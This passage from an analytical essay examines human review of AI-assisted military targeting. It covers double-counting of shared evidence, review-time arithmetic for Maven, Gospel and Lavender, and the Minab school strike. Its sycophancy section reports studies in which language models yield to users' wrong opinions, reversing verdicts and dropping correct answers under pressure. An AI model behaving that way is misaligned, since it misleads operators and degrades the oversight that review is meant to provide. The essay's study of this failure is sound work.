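4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16:1, which is 94%.

But there is still only one entry, and it supports odds of only 4:1, or 80%. If an approver then reads a brief that relies on that entry and also agrees, the same mistake raises the odds to 64:1, or 98%. The approver would expect one or two of 100 such buildings to be civilian, when about 20 are.

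The mistake can change the decision. With the harm figures from the earlier example, staff should keep the label "military" only if the odds are above 5:1, so they should remove it at 4:1 but would keep it at 16:1. The operator's reading shows that the model copied the entry correctly, but not that the entry is right.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates how much damage it does. The model in the paper measures how informative each source is by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what a person knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's evidence. T is the sum of the three, and λ measures how far the person's evidence and the AI's overlap. If the person ignores the overlap, the expected squared error is

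1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

Suppose all three precisions equal 1. A person working alone then has an expected error of 0.50. With the AI's help, the error falls to 0.33 if their evidence does not overlap (λ = 0) and to 0.44 if λ is 0.5, but rises to 0.56 if they have the same evidence (λ = 1). So a person who double-counts can still benefit from the AI's help when it has some new evidence, but is better off alone when it has none.

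*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate when the overlap is high, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. The paper recommends training the AI to supply what the person lacks.

Professionals make this mistake too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent, although they also gave the AI too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The paper concludes that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI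 help.

Provenance prevents the double count if the software uses it. The model's label, the operator's agreement and the brief each carry a reference to the database entry. Before combining statements, the software groups those that share an origin and counts each group once. The entry therefore multiplies the odds by four only once, however many people agree with it. The local source's report has a different origin, so it counts separately.

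To refine a judgement over several exchanges, operators have to write down why they agree, since clicking "accept" does not show what the agreement is based on. Their own remarks need references too. If an operator tells the model that a building is probably a store, and the model's next summary lists "analyst assessment: store", the summary is repeating the operator's own guess.

### Models that agree with the operator

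Language models tend to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers often prefer ones that agree with them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a model picks examples to fit whatever the user has just suggested, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the facts. Each example then makes the user more confident, although it contains no information about the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change. If the odds favour "military" by 4:1, four operators in five would suggest "military" and become surer of it, while the fifth would become just as sure of "civilian".

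Current models still do this often. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight widely used models over five messages, in 390 everyday scenarios. Between 26% and 64% of the conversations ended in a sycophancy failure, depending on the model. An AI judge scored the conversations. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause these failures, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

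The number of turns seems to matter. In the FIGS conversations, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly over five replies. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. The three small open models it tested gave in more often when a user expressed a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user expressed it once.

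A standing instruction to put accuracy first cut the FIGS failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%. The judge never found a model refusing to update when the user supplied good evidence, with or without the instruction. The instruction also made replies colder, which would presumably be acceptable in a headquarters.

Models are most easily swayed by a user's opinion in borderline cases. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong. They then added a line in which the user gave the opposite verdict, and compared the result with the same conversation without it. When the user sounded fairly confident, the line's effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's own answers had been split than on stories where it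 had always given the same answer. The line increased how often Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on its ten borderline stories. It had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

This is a problem for deferral, because the doubtful cases referred to people are the ones in which the model is most likely to repeat what the person suggests.

Huang and Zhang's moral stories have no agreed right answers, so that test measured how far the models moved, not whether they moved towards an error. In a separate arithmetic test, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any working. The wording of the challenge also mattered. GPT-5 mini reversed itself more than any other model when the user stated an opinion, but hardly moved when the user mildly disputed its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026)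 also warns that a benchmark's fixed wording affects how sycophantic a model appears. A headquarters would therefore have to test its model with the kinds of remarks its own operators make.

Working from imagery does not obviously protect a model from sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures and found sycophancy rates over several turns ranging from below 1% to above 90%, depending on the model and the set of pictures.

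Sycophancy's effect on people is less certain than its effect on models' answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that sycophancy research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied people's choices. All the models it tested gave more considerations for a user's view than against it, but even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices.

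None of these measurements used military material. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, discusses targeting and planning software but offers only theory. He expects sycophancy to worsen users' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organisations trust the software too much in the long term. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models in simulated military planning and found that all of them selected some civilian targets. It warns that operators may accept such suggestions uncritically, but it did not test whether the models agreed with their users.

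The US military knows about sycophancy but does not yet have an adequate fix, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which is based on an interview with Manson. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects the people who use it.

### The pull of the first answer

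Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later estimates towards it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most robust findings in research on human decisions. If the model first gives an estimate of 80%, an operator who later hears of patients at the door may lower it only to 65%, when the evidence supports 40%.

Wilcox and Metcalf saw something similar in another War College wargame that July. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors discouraged its use at first, and as soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one member replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. In their other exercise,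 by contrast, the students ended up with a far less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended.

A model's fluent writing may strengthen the anchoring effect. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that language models present even wrong outputs in confident, well-structured prose, so an untrained operator has trouble telling a reliable recommendation from a plausible but invented one.

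Models also anchor on their own earlier answers. Huang and Zhang inserted into the conversation an answer that the model rarely gave, as if it had already committed to it. The model then switched back only about half as often as it would have when answering afresh, and about 40% as often when the inserted answer came with a paragraph of reasons. An operator who wants a second reading from the same model should therefore start a new conversation that leaves out the first reading, though even then the second reading is not new evidence.

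*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that earlier studies found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. As its title indicates, asking a model for several estimates does not reliably correct this bias. Published rates of anchoring also depend heavily on how researchers run the test, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* showed using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and method.

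### Four ways to keep judgements apart

The operator can assess the evidence before seeing the model's answer, and write down a label, a probability and the reasons. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, mentions such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they rely on a recommendation. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that these measures, one of which asked people for their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so operators will probably complain about this step.

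The wargame suggests that people need to commit to their own answer before using the tool, and that a delay alone is not enough. The operator should also withhold that answer from the model until it has given its own, because a model is more likely to agree with an opinion the operator has already stated. Making an unaided judgement in every case takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

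**Asking for the case against.** Batista and Griffiths tested something close to this with 557 people recruited online. Participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers were even). In each of three rounds, they proposed a rule, rated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
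|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, no special instructions | 5.9% |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| At random, ignoring the participant's rule | 29.5% |

Contradiction did better than ordinary behaviour, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Random sequences did far better than either. This suggests asking first for everything known about the building, with dates, and only then for reasons why it might not be a store. "What is this building used for?" is also a better opening question than "Is this a depot?" because it doesn't suggest an answer. Participants took a median of 5.4 minutes to complete the whole study, but a number puzzle is much simpler than an intelligence file.

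**A second reviewer** sees the evidence but not the first verdict, whether it came from the model or the operator. The closest working example is breast-cancer screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read each scan. In a 2015 Dutch study, Klompenhouwer and colleagues found that screening caught a larger share of cancers when the second radiologist had not seen the first one's verdict. No comparable trial in military intelligence seems to be public.

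A second reviewer roughly doubles the reading time. Giving this person a different source where one exists, such as the local report instead of the database, keeps both reviewers from relying on the same outdated entry.

If a form offers only "military" and "civilian", an operator who is 55% sure of one has to claim more than they know, so the form should also allow "undetermined" as a final answer. Forced answers also distort what models report. When Huang and Zhang required a yes or a no, pressure from the user pushed models towards "no", both when asked if the action in a story was wrong and when asked if it was acceptable. Those two answers mean opposite things, so part of the shift was unrelated to what happened in the stories.

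No published trial seems to have tested an "undetermined" option in target work. The option adds no reading time, but it creates a queue of open cases that need sensors, and tired operators may use it to avoid hard decisions. A headquarters can discourage this by requiring operators who choose "undetermined" to name the observation that would settle the case. In some cases that observation will never be made, and "undetermined" then has to be acceptable as the final judgement, with the building kept off the list of nominations.

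### Is there time for any of this?

One objection is that nobody has time for a long conversation about each target in a war. GZERO Media reports, citing Manson, that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. Discussing each of those 5,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 833 hours a day, which would require more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts.

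The objection holds for long conversations, but most of the useful steps are short. Asking for the source, its date and what would change the answer takes one turn. Provenance software removes double counting without any conversation. If staff use the full procedure only for the 100 most contested of 5,000 cases, and each takes ten minutes, the work takes about 17 hours, which two or three people could manage. The hard part is choosing the right 100, because a mistake made with confidence will not look contested.

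The evidence on sycophancy is also a reason to keep conversations short. A sensible rule would allow another turn only if it brings new evidence, tests an assumption or introduces a rival hypothesis, so an operator could not keep asking the model "Are you sure?"

The pressure to skip even these steps will grow during a campaign. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks a force runs through its prepared targets and commanders start demanding new ones. The new targets have had the least preparation, so skipping steps to save a few minutes is riskier with them.

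When a target may soon move, the operator might have time for only one question. A good one would be "What is the newest source, and how old is it?" If the answer is a single database entry from three years ago, the operator has good reason to leave the case open.

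## How much checking the available time allows

The number of cases and the number of people sharing them determine whether an operator has time to ask even one question. Armed forces promise that a person reviews each target, but a review could take twenty seconds or two days. Three measurements would make these promises comparable: the minutes spent on each case, the number of independent sources consulted, and the share of nominated targets that reviewers reject.

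Each measurement can be misleading on its own. A reviewer can spend ten minutes rereading one old database entry, or open three reports that all copy it. A low rejection rate could mean that the nominations are accurate or that reviewers aren't reading them. To tell which, a headquarters needs a separate estimate of how many nominations are wrong. If one in ten is wrong and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors.

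No armed force seems to publish any of these measurements. The public figures cover staff and targets and give only a rough idea of the time available for review.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

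The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Such exercises test speed and coordination well, but they are less good at testing whether a staff would notice that a warehouse had become a clinic. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting was.

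Several publications repeat the comparison, which can make it look better supported than it is. CSIS quotes Probasco's wording and links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and cite Probasco's earlier work. All three accounts therefore come from one piece of research.

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

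### Targets processed, nominated and struck

Reports often use "targets" for possible targets that a system has processed, those that somebody has nominated and those that a force has struck. Many possible targets should drop out before a strike.

GZERO Media, citing Katrina Manson's reporting, says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it gained language models and 5,000 afterwards. It does not define "process", which could mean anything from matching a detection with other data to completing a full target file. The figures may also restate an anonymous NGA official's claim that language models made targeting five times faster, since Manson reported that too.

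No comparable American figure for nominations seems to be public.

CSIS writes that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier number. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson said she thought the total had reached 6,000 within ten days, and that Central Command's latest count was 7,800. The interview came out on 27 March, four weeks into the war. These figures imply about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of about 550 a day over the next nine, and apparently fewer per day after that.

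US forces therefore never struck close to 5,000 targets a day, so that number should not be used to calculate how long approvers had for each target. Even with 1,000 strikes in a day, a single commander working all 24 hours would have had only 86 seconds for each. Several people must have shared the approvals, or commanders must have approved targets in groups or before the war began. The public accounts do not make clear which.

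### A hypothetical shift

The following example is hypothetical and does not describe any real headquarters. Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, with no breaks and no other duties. Together they have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes.

| Cases to review | Minutes per case, one review | Minutes per case, two reviews of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

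A reviewer with 14.4 minutes could open the image, check the date of each source and ask the model what would change its answer, but with 2.9 minutes could perhaps do only one of these properly. A headquarters would need 100 reviewers to keep 14.4 minutes for each of 5,000 cases.

An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. With 5,000 cases, they could spend one minute on each of 4,500 and almost 20 minutes on each of the other 500. This is sensible if they can tell which 500 need the extra time. But if 1% of the 4,500 quick cases were wrong, the reviewers would have spent one minute on each of those 45 errors.

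The largest omission from this arithmetic is work done earlier. Staff may have prepared a target months before a war, with days of research and a lawyer's advice, so that the reviewer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. The first day of a planned campaign probably relies heavily on targets prepared this way. Manson told Bateman that many of the targets in Iran would have been on the move or not chosen in advance, but she did not give the proportions.

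Targets prepared in advance still need to be checked on the day of the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that American officers used outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike that hit the school at Minab.

Cases also vary in difficulty, which the example leaves out. A reviewer can dismiss some in seconds because the supposed launcher is plainly a tractor, and can consider forty vehicles in one convoy together. Other cases have to wait hours for a sensor. Reviewers also take meal breaks, attend briefings and hand over to the next shift, so they have fewer minutes than the table shows.

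### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most specific public testimony about review times comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military uses an AI system called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass them on to forces in the field. Another system, Lavender, reportedly gives threat scores to individuals.

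Israeli officials have described the Gospel mainly by how many targets it generates. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until 2023, said that it generated 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. Human analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. But NPR reported that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war came from the Gospel. Kohavi's rate would have led to about 550 attacks over the full eleven days of the war, so either the system ran for only part of it or one of the figures is wrong.

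In the war that began in October 2023, the numbers were much higher. The Israeli military said that the division that uses the Gospel had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November. By mid-December, the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets. NPR noted that it was unclear how many of the Gospel's recommendations had led to attacks, so these figures cannot show what share the analysts rejected.

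In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. They said that Lavender had at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, checking dozens a day, and contributing nothing beyond a "stamp of approval". According to +972, officers often checked only that the target was a man.

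The same officers said the military approved broad use of Lavender after a sample of its list proved 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 men were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would not have caught any of them, whether the check took 20 seconds or a minute.

The short checks also seem to have been partly a choice about how much care a low-ranking suspect deserved. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, a small part of a working day, though the officer probably had other duties. Another officer defended the short checks, saying that in wartime there is no time to take every target through the full identification process. One therefore accepts the AI's margin of error, the officer said, instead of using people and time on a junior militant.

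The Israeli military rejects this account. It called Lavender only a database and stated that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. But the directives don't show what analysts did in practice, which is what the officers described. The military's description of its rules and the officers' account could both be accurate if some units ignored the rules.

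The testimony comes from anonymous officers, and the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate. The Guardian also published the accounts, but it received them from +972 and its partner Local Call, so its report is not independent confirmation. The officer spoke of the time spent "at this stage", which might mean one step in a longer process or one period of the war. Other analysts may have worked on the same names before or afterwards.

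In 2026 Haaretz obtained internal military documents about Server in the Sky, software on Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets and determines which information to relay to commanders. Haaretz reported that the military used it extensively over Gaza. The documents confirm that AI had a large role in finding targets, but they concern a different system from Lavender and do not establish how long analysts spent on each name Lavender produced. Records of when analysts opened and closed each file could show this, if the military kept them and allowed an independent body to see them.

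### What witnesses and users have described

There is less American evidence about hurried checking. GZERO Media reports that the officer who described clicking "accept, accept, accept" was an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He could see little of why the software had flagged each potential target. Manson takes this as a sign that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding.

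Speeding up might have been reasonable if the software had been right in the cases he had examined closely. But his account does not include how many suggestions he accepted, how many were wrong or whether anybody checked them afterwards. He was accepting potential targets, and others still had to approve any strike, but those people might take his click as a sign that somebody had examined the target.

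In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses thought human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Three of them discussed approval given without time to check: Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

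The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, also lists witnesses from Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but none from the Pentagon. The commission added Abraham's article on Lavender to the record. The witnesses could explain convincingly why an approval might involve no real check, but only the Pentagon could have supplied the American review times needed to test their argument.

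Lawmakers had already asked for some of this information in March, when more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Minab strike. They asked whether people review AI's work in selecting targets and "at what point", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The timing matters because a review before the model combines its sources is very different from one after it has written the brief. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

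### Does faster software leave more time for hard cases?

Supporters of these systems reply that the software reduces the time people spend on drudgery and leaves them more time for judgement. CSIS argues that when AI does the first analysis, analysts can focus on what matters most. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven in its early years, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it.

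If that is roughly right, the reply is strong. Suppose the 20 hypothetical reviewers had worked in the old way on 1,000 cases. They would have had 14.4 minutes for each case and spent 3% of that, or 26 seconds, thinking about it. If software did all the gathering, they could take on 5,000 cases and still have 2.9 minutes to think about each, more than six times as long.

The result is different if the headquarters also cuts its staff. For a staff of 2,000, 3% of everyone's time equals the full-time work of 60 people. A cell of 20 that did nothing but analysis would supply a third of that. If it handled as many targets as the larger staff, each target would get a third as much human thought.

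Both calculations are more precise than Cukor's remark justifies, because it was a rough impression of work before these technologies, not a measurement of the 2003 cell. Many of the 2,000 presumably did not analyse targets. Still, the calculations show that the reply depends on what commanders do with any time the software frees. They can use it for harder cases, use it for more targets or reduce the staff.

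There is some evidence of how militaries use the time AI saves. Those who hope for 1,000 decisions an hour plan to use it to make more decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list manpower savings, speed and flexibility as the expected benefits of AI in air planning, and say that quality and human judgement can be maintained. Officers who spoke to +972 described pressure for more targets after October 2023. None of this proves that review became shallower in any American headquarters, but it gives little reason to assume that the saved time goes to doubtful cases.

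War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* takes a position between the supporters and the critics, arguing that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements must remain human, and use the same AI technology to strengthen oversight. On this view, governments have to require extra time for hard cases, because faster software will not create it by itself.

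### The data that would settle it

A headquarters could test the supporters' reply by comparing the number of reviewers, the number of cases and the time spent on each case before and after it adopted the software. The average time matters less than the time spent on the most difficult tenth of cases. If the reply is right, reviewers should spend less time on obvious cases and more on disputed ones. If they spend less time on both, the headquarters has used the time saved for something else.

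The headquarters could test whether the reviews work by mixing in old cases whose correct answers it knows, including some that were first labelled wrongly, and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. Review time alone would not show this. The headquarters would have to ensure that the test cases could not lead to a real strike. If reviewers caught fewer of the errors as the daily caseload rose, that would be good evidence that they were working too fast.

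It would also have to keep the cases that reviewers reject. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Without those cases, nobody can calculate the rejection rate or teach the model what a false alarm looks like.

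A force could publish most of these figures as totals without identifying any target or sensor. In the United States, though, even the basic records may be incomplete. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece critical of military AI, reports that the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024 and said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Without records of AI use, nobody can compare the strikes that AI supported with the rest.

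## When context does not reach the reviewer: the Minab school strike

Armed forces want a person to review each target partly because people know things that software does not. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. Staff had reviewed the site several times over the years without removing it from the target list.

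### The argument for a human reviewer

The case for human review usually rests on three premises:

1. The model lacks some of the context needed to judge a target.
2. The reviewer has that context.
3. The reviewer can apply it before the strike.

If all three are true, review will catch many of the mistakes a model makes because it lacks context, but the argument fails if any one is false. A reviewer who knows the town well can do little with that knowledge in twenty seconds. A reviewer who has a whole day but only the model's file can find mistakes in how the model read the file, but not mistakes in the file itself.

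The argument depends on the reviewer having the context. The second premise is easy to accept too quickly because somebody, such as a resident of the town or an analyst in another office, nearly always has it.

### How the school stayed on the list

The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an earlier report on the databases, and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report from July. Together they give the following sequence, in which the "Guard" is Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose navy had buildings on the same block as the school.

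| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The future school and the base share one compound | Satellite images |
| By 2016 or 2017 | Walls and a separate entrance divide the school from the base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes to the site in a tool that has no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
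| Before 2026 | Staff review the site more than once but leave the entry as a Guard facility | Unnamed officials |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven with other possible targets and emerges as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| February 2026 | The site passes through several stages of human review, and commanders approve it | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Missile fragments, satellite images, UN investigators |

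Anyone can check the satellite images, and the evidence about the missile is also strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. A New York Times analysis carried by TribLive found precision strikes on at least six Guard buildings as well as the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told the newspaper that every hit was "picture perfect". The missile therefore probably hit the location given in its target file, which means the mistake was in the file.

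Nearly everything reported about what happened inside the Pentagon comes from unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated Bloomberg's findings in September, but their reports trace back to the same officials and don't independently confirm them. The best-supported finding is that the record was out of date, which Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times each reported from their own sources. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from Bloomberg's sources, and the claim that commanders bypassed warnings comes from CNN's.

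Retellings have also made the 2019 note sound more explicit. The Los Angeles Times reported that the analyst logged remarks about modifications to the site. The Decoder's headline describes a note "saying one was a school". In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that American intelligence had warned that the school should be removed from the list. If the analyst wrote only that a wall had appeared, a reader would still have had to look again to find out why.

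Counts of the dead differ. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 had died, but did not call this a final count. Iranian state media reported in March that the strike killed at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives that total as 182. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Iran's Press TV for 168 dead in total, including 123 children. The figure 168 therefore appears both as the number of children killed and as the total number of dead, possibly because someone confused the two early on.

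The Minab prosecutor gave the most detailed count, listing 156 dead. According to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, they included 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers and seven parents. Amnesty International also reports 156 dead, including 120 children.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which began in March. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had also held off on ordering the third stage of the usual damage assessment, an intelligence review meant to help determine what had happened. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Months after the strike, the Pentagon still says it is investigating, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News.

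The UN mission found in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes quotes the crime of attacking a civilian object, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the crime of indiscriminate attack. The accounts may differ because the mission also examined a second strike, at Lamerd. The report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN council that received it.

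### Did the software lack the context?

The first premise seems true of Minab. Maven listed the site as a Guard facility, and no public account suggests that the listing included the 2019 note. But the software lacked this context because people had failed to put it in the record.

The main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, according to The Decoder. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official described why entries age. Specialists designate a building years in advance, with layers of oversight, but nobody necessarily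 looks at it again until a commander considers a strike.

Former military officials therefore blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports their view that the compound was a "deliberate" target, taken from a list staff had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

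This account explains well where the mistake began, but it is less convincing as a defence of the software. A program told to look for signs of civilian use would have found the school. Central Command had Maven, which handled the site without raising any doubt about it, as far as anyone has reported. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) relays the view of former officials that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. That may well be right, but it is not very reassuring if nobody had programmed them to check whether a record was still true.

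Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies, according to officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It added that nothing showed its software was to blame for the strike. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

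Both claims can be true. The software may have done what its contract required, while staff did not perform a check that they believed the software was doing. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This shows that such a check was technically possible within months, though it does not prove that the company was at fault in February.

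The evidence that a language model played a direct part in the strike is weak. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Defense One (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly recommend targets and instead helped coordinate other models and modules. Albergotti writes that language models scan and summarise documents for Maven. No public account establishes that a language model chose the school or summarised its file.

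### Many reviewers and one old record

At Minab, the argument fails most clearly on its second premise. Reviews of this kind have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to officials whose accounts The New Indian Express summarises, confidence that the site was military stayed high as the target moved through the stages of review. A human was in the loop at every stage, and each reviewer seems to have started from the same entry.

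NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the dividing walls had already stood for at least two years. A commercial image from 2018 also showed the football pitch and play markings. Gizmodo relays a Washington Post reporter's observation that the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

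Perhaps the image was older than reported, or too coarse to show a playground. Or perhaps it showed the yard, but people who believed they were looking at a base took it for part of the base. In that case, a newer image might not have been enough unless somebody also asked whether the building was still military.

Adding reviewers does little when they all depend on the same record. Take six reviewers, each with a 50% chance of catching a wrong label. If their chances are independent, all six miss it with a probability of

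0.5⁶ = 0.016, or 1.6%.

Now suppose that in 80% of wrong files there is nothing to make any reader doubt the label, while in the other 20% each reviewer again has an independent 50% chance. The probability that all six miss the mistake becomes

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.803, or about 80%.

The figures are invented, but the lesson does not depend on them. Even a hundred reviewers could not bring the second result below 80% unless one of them had a different source.

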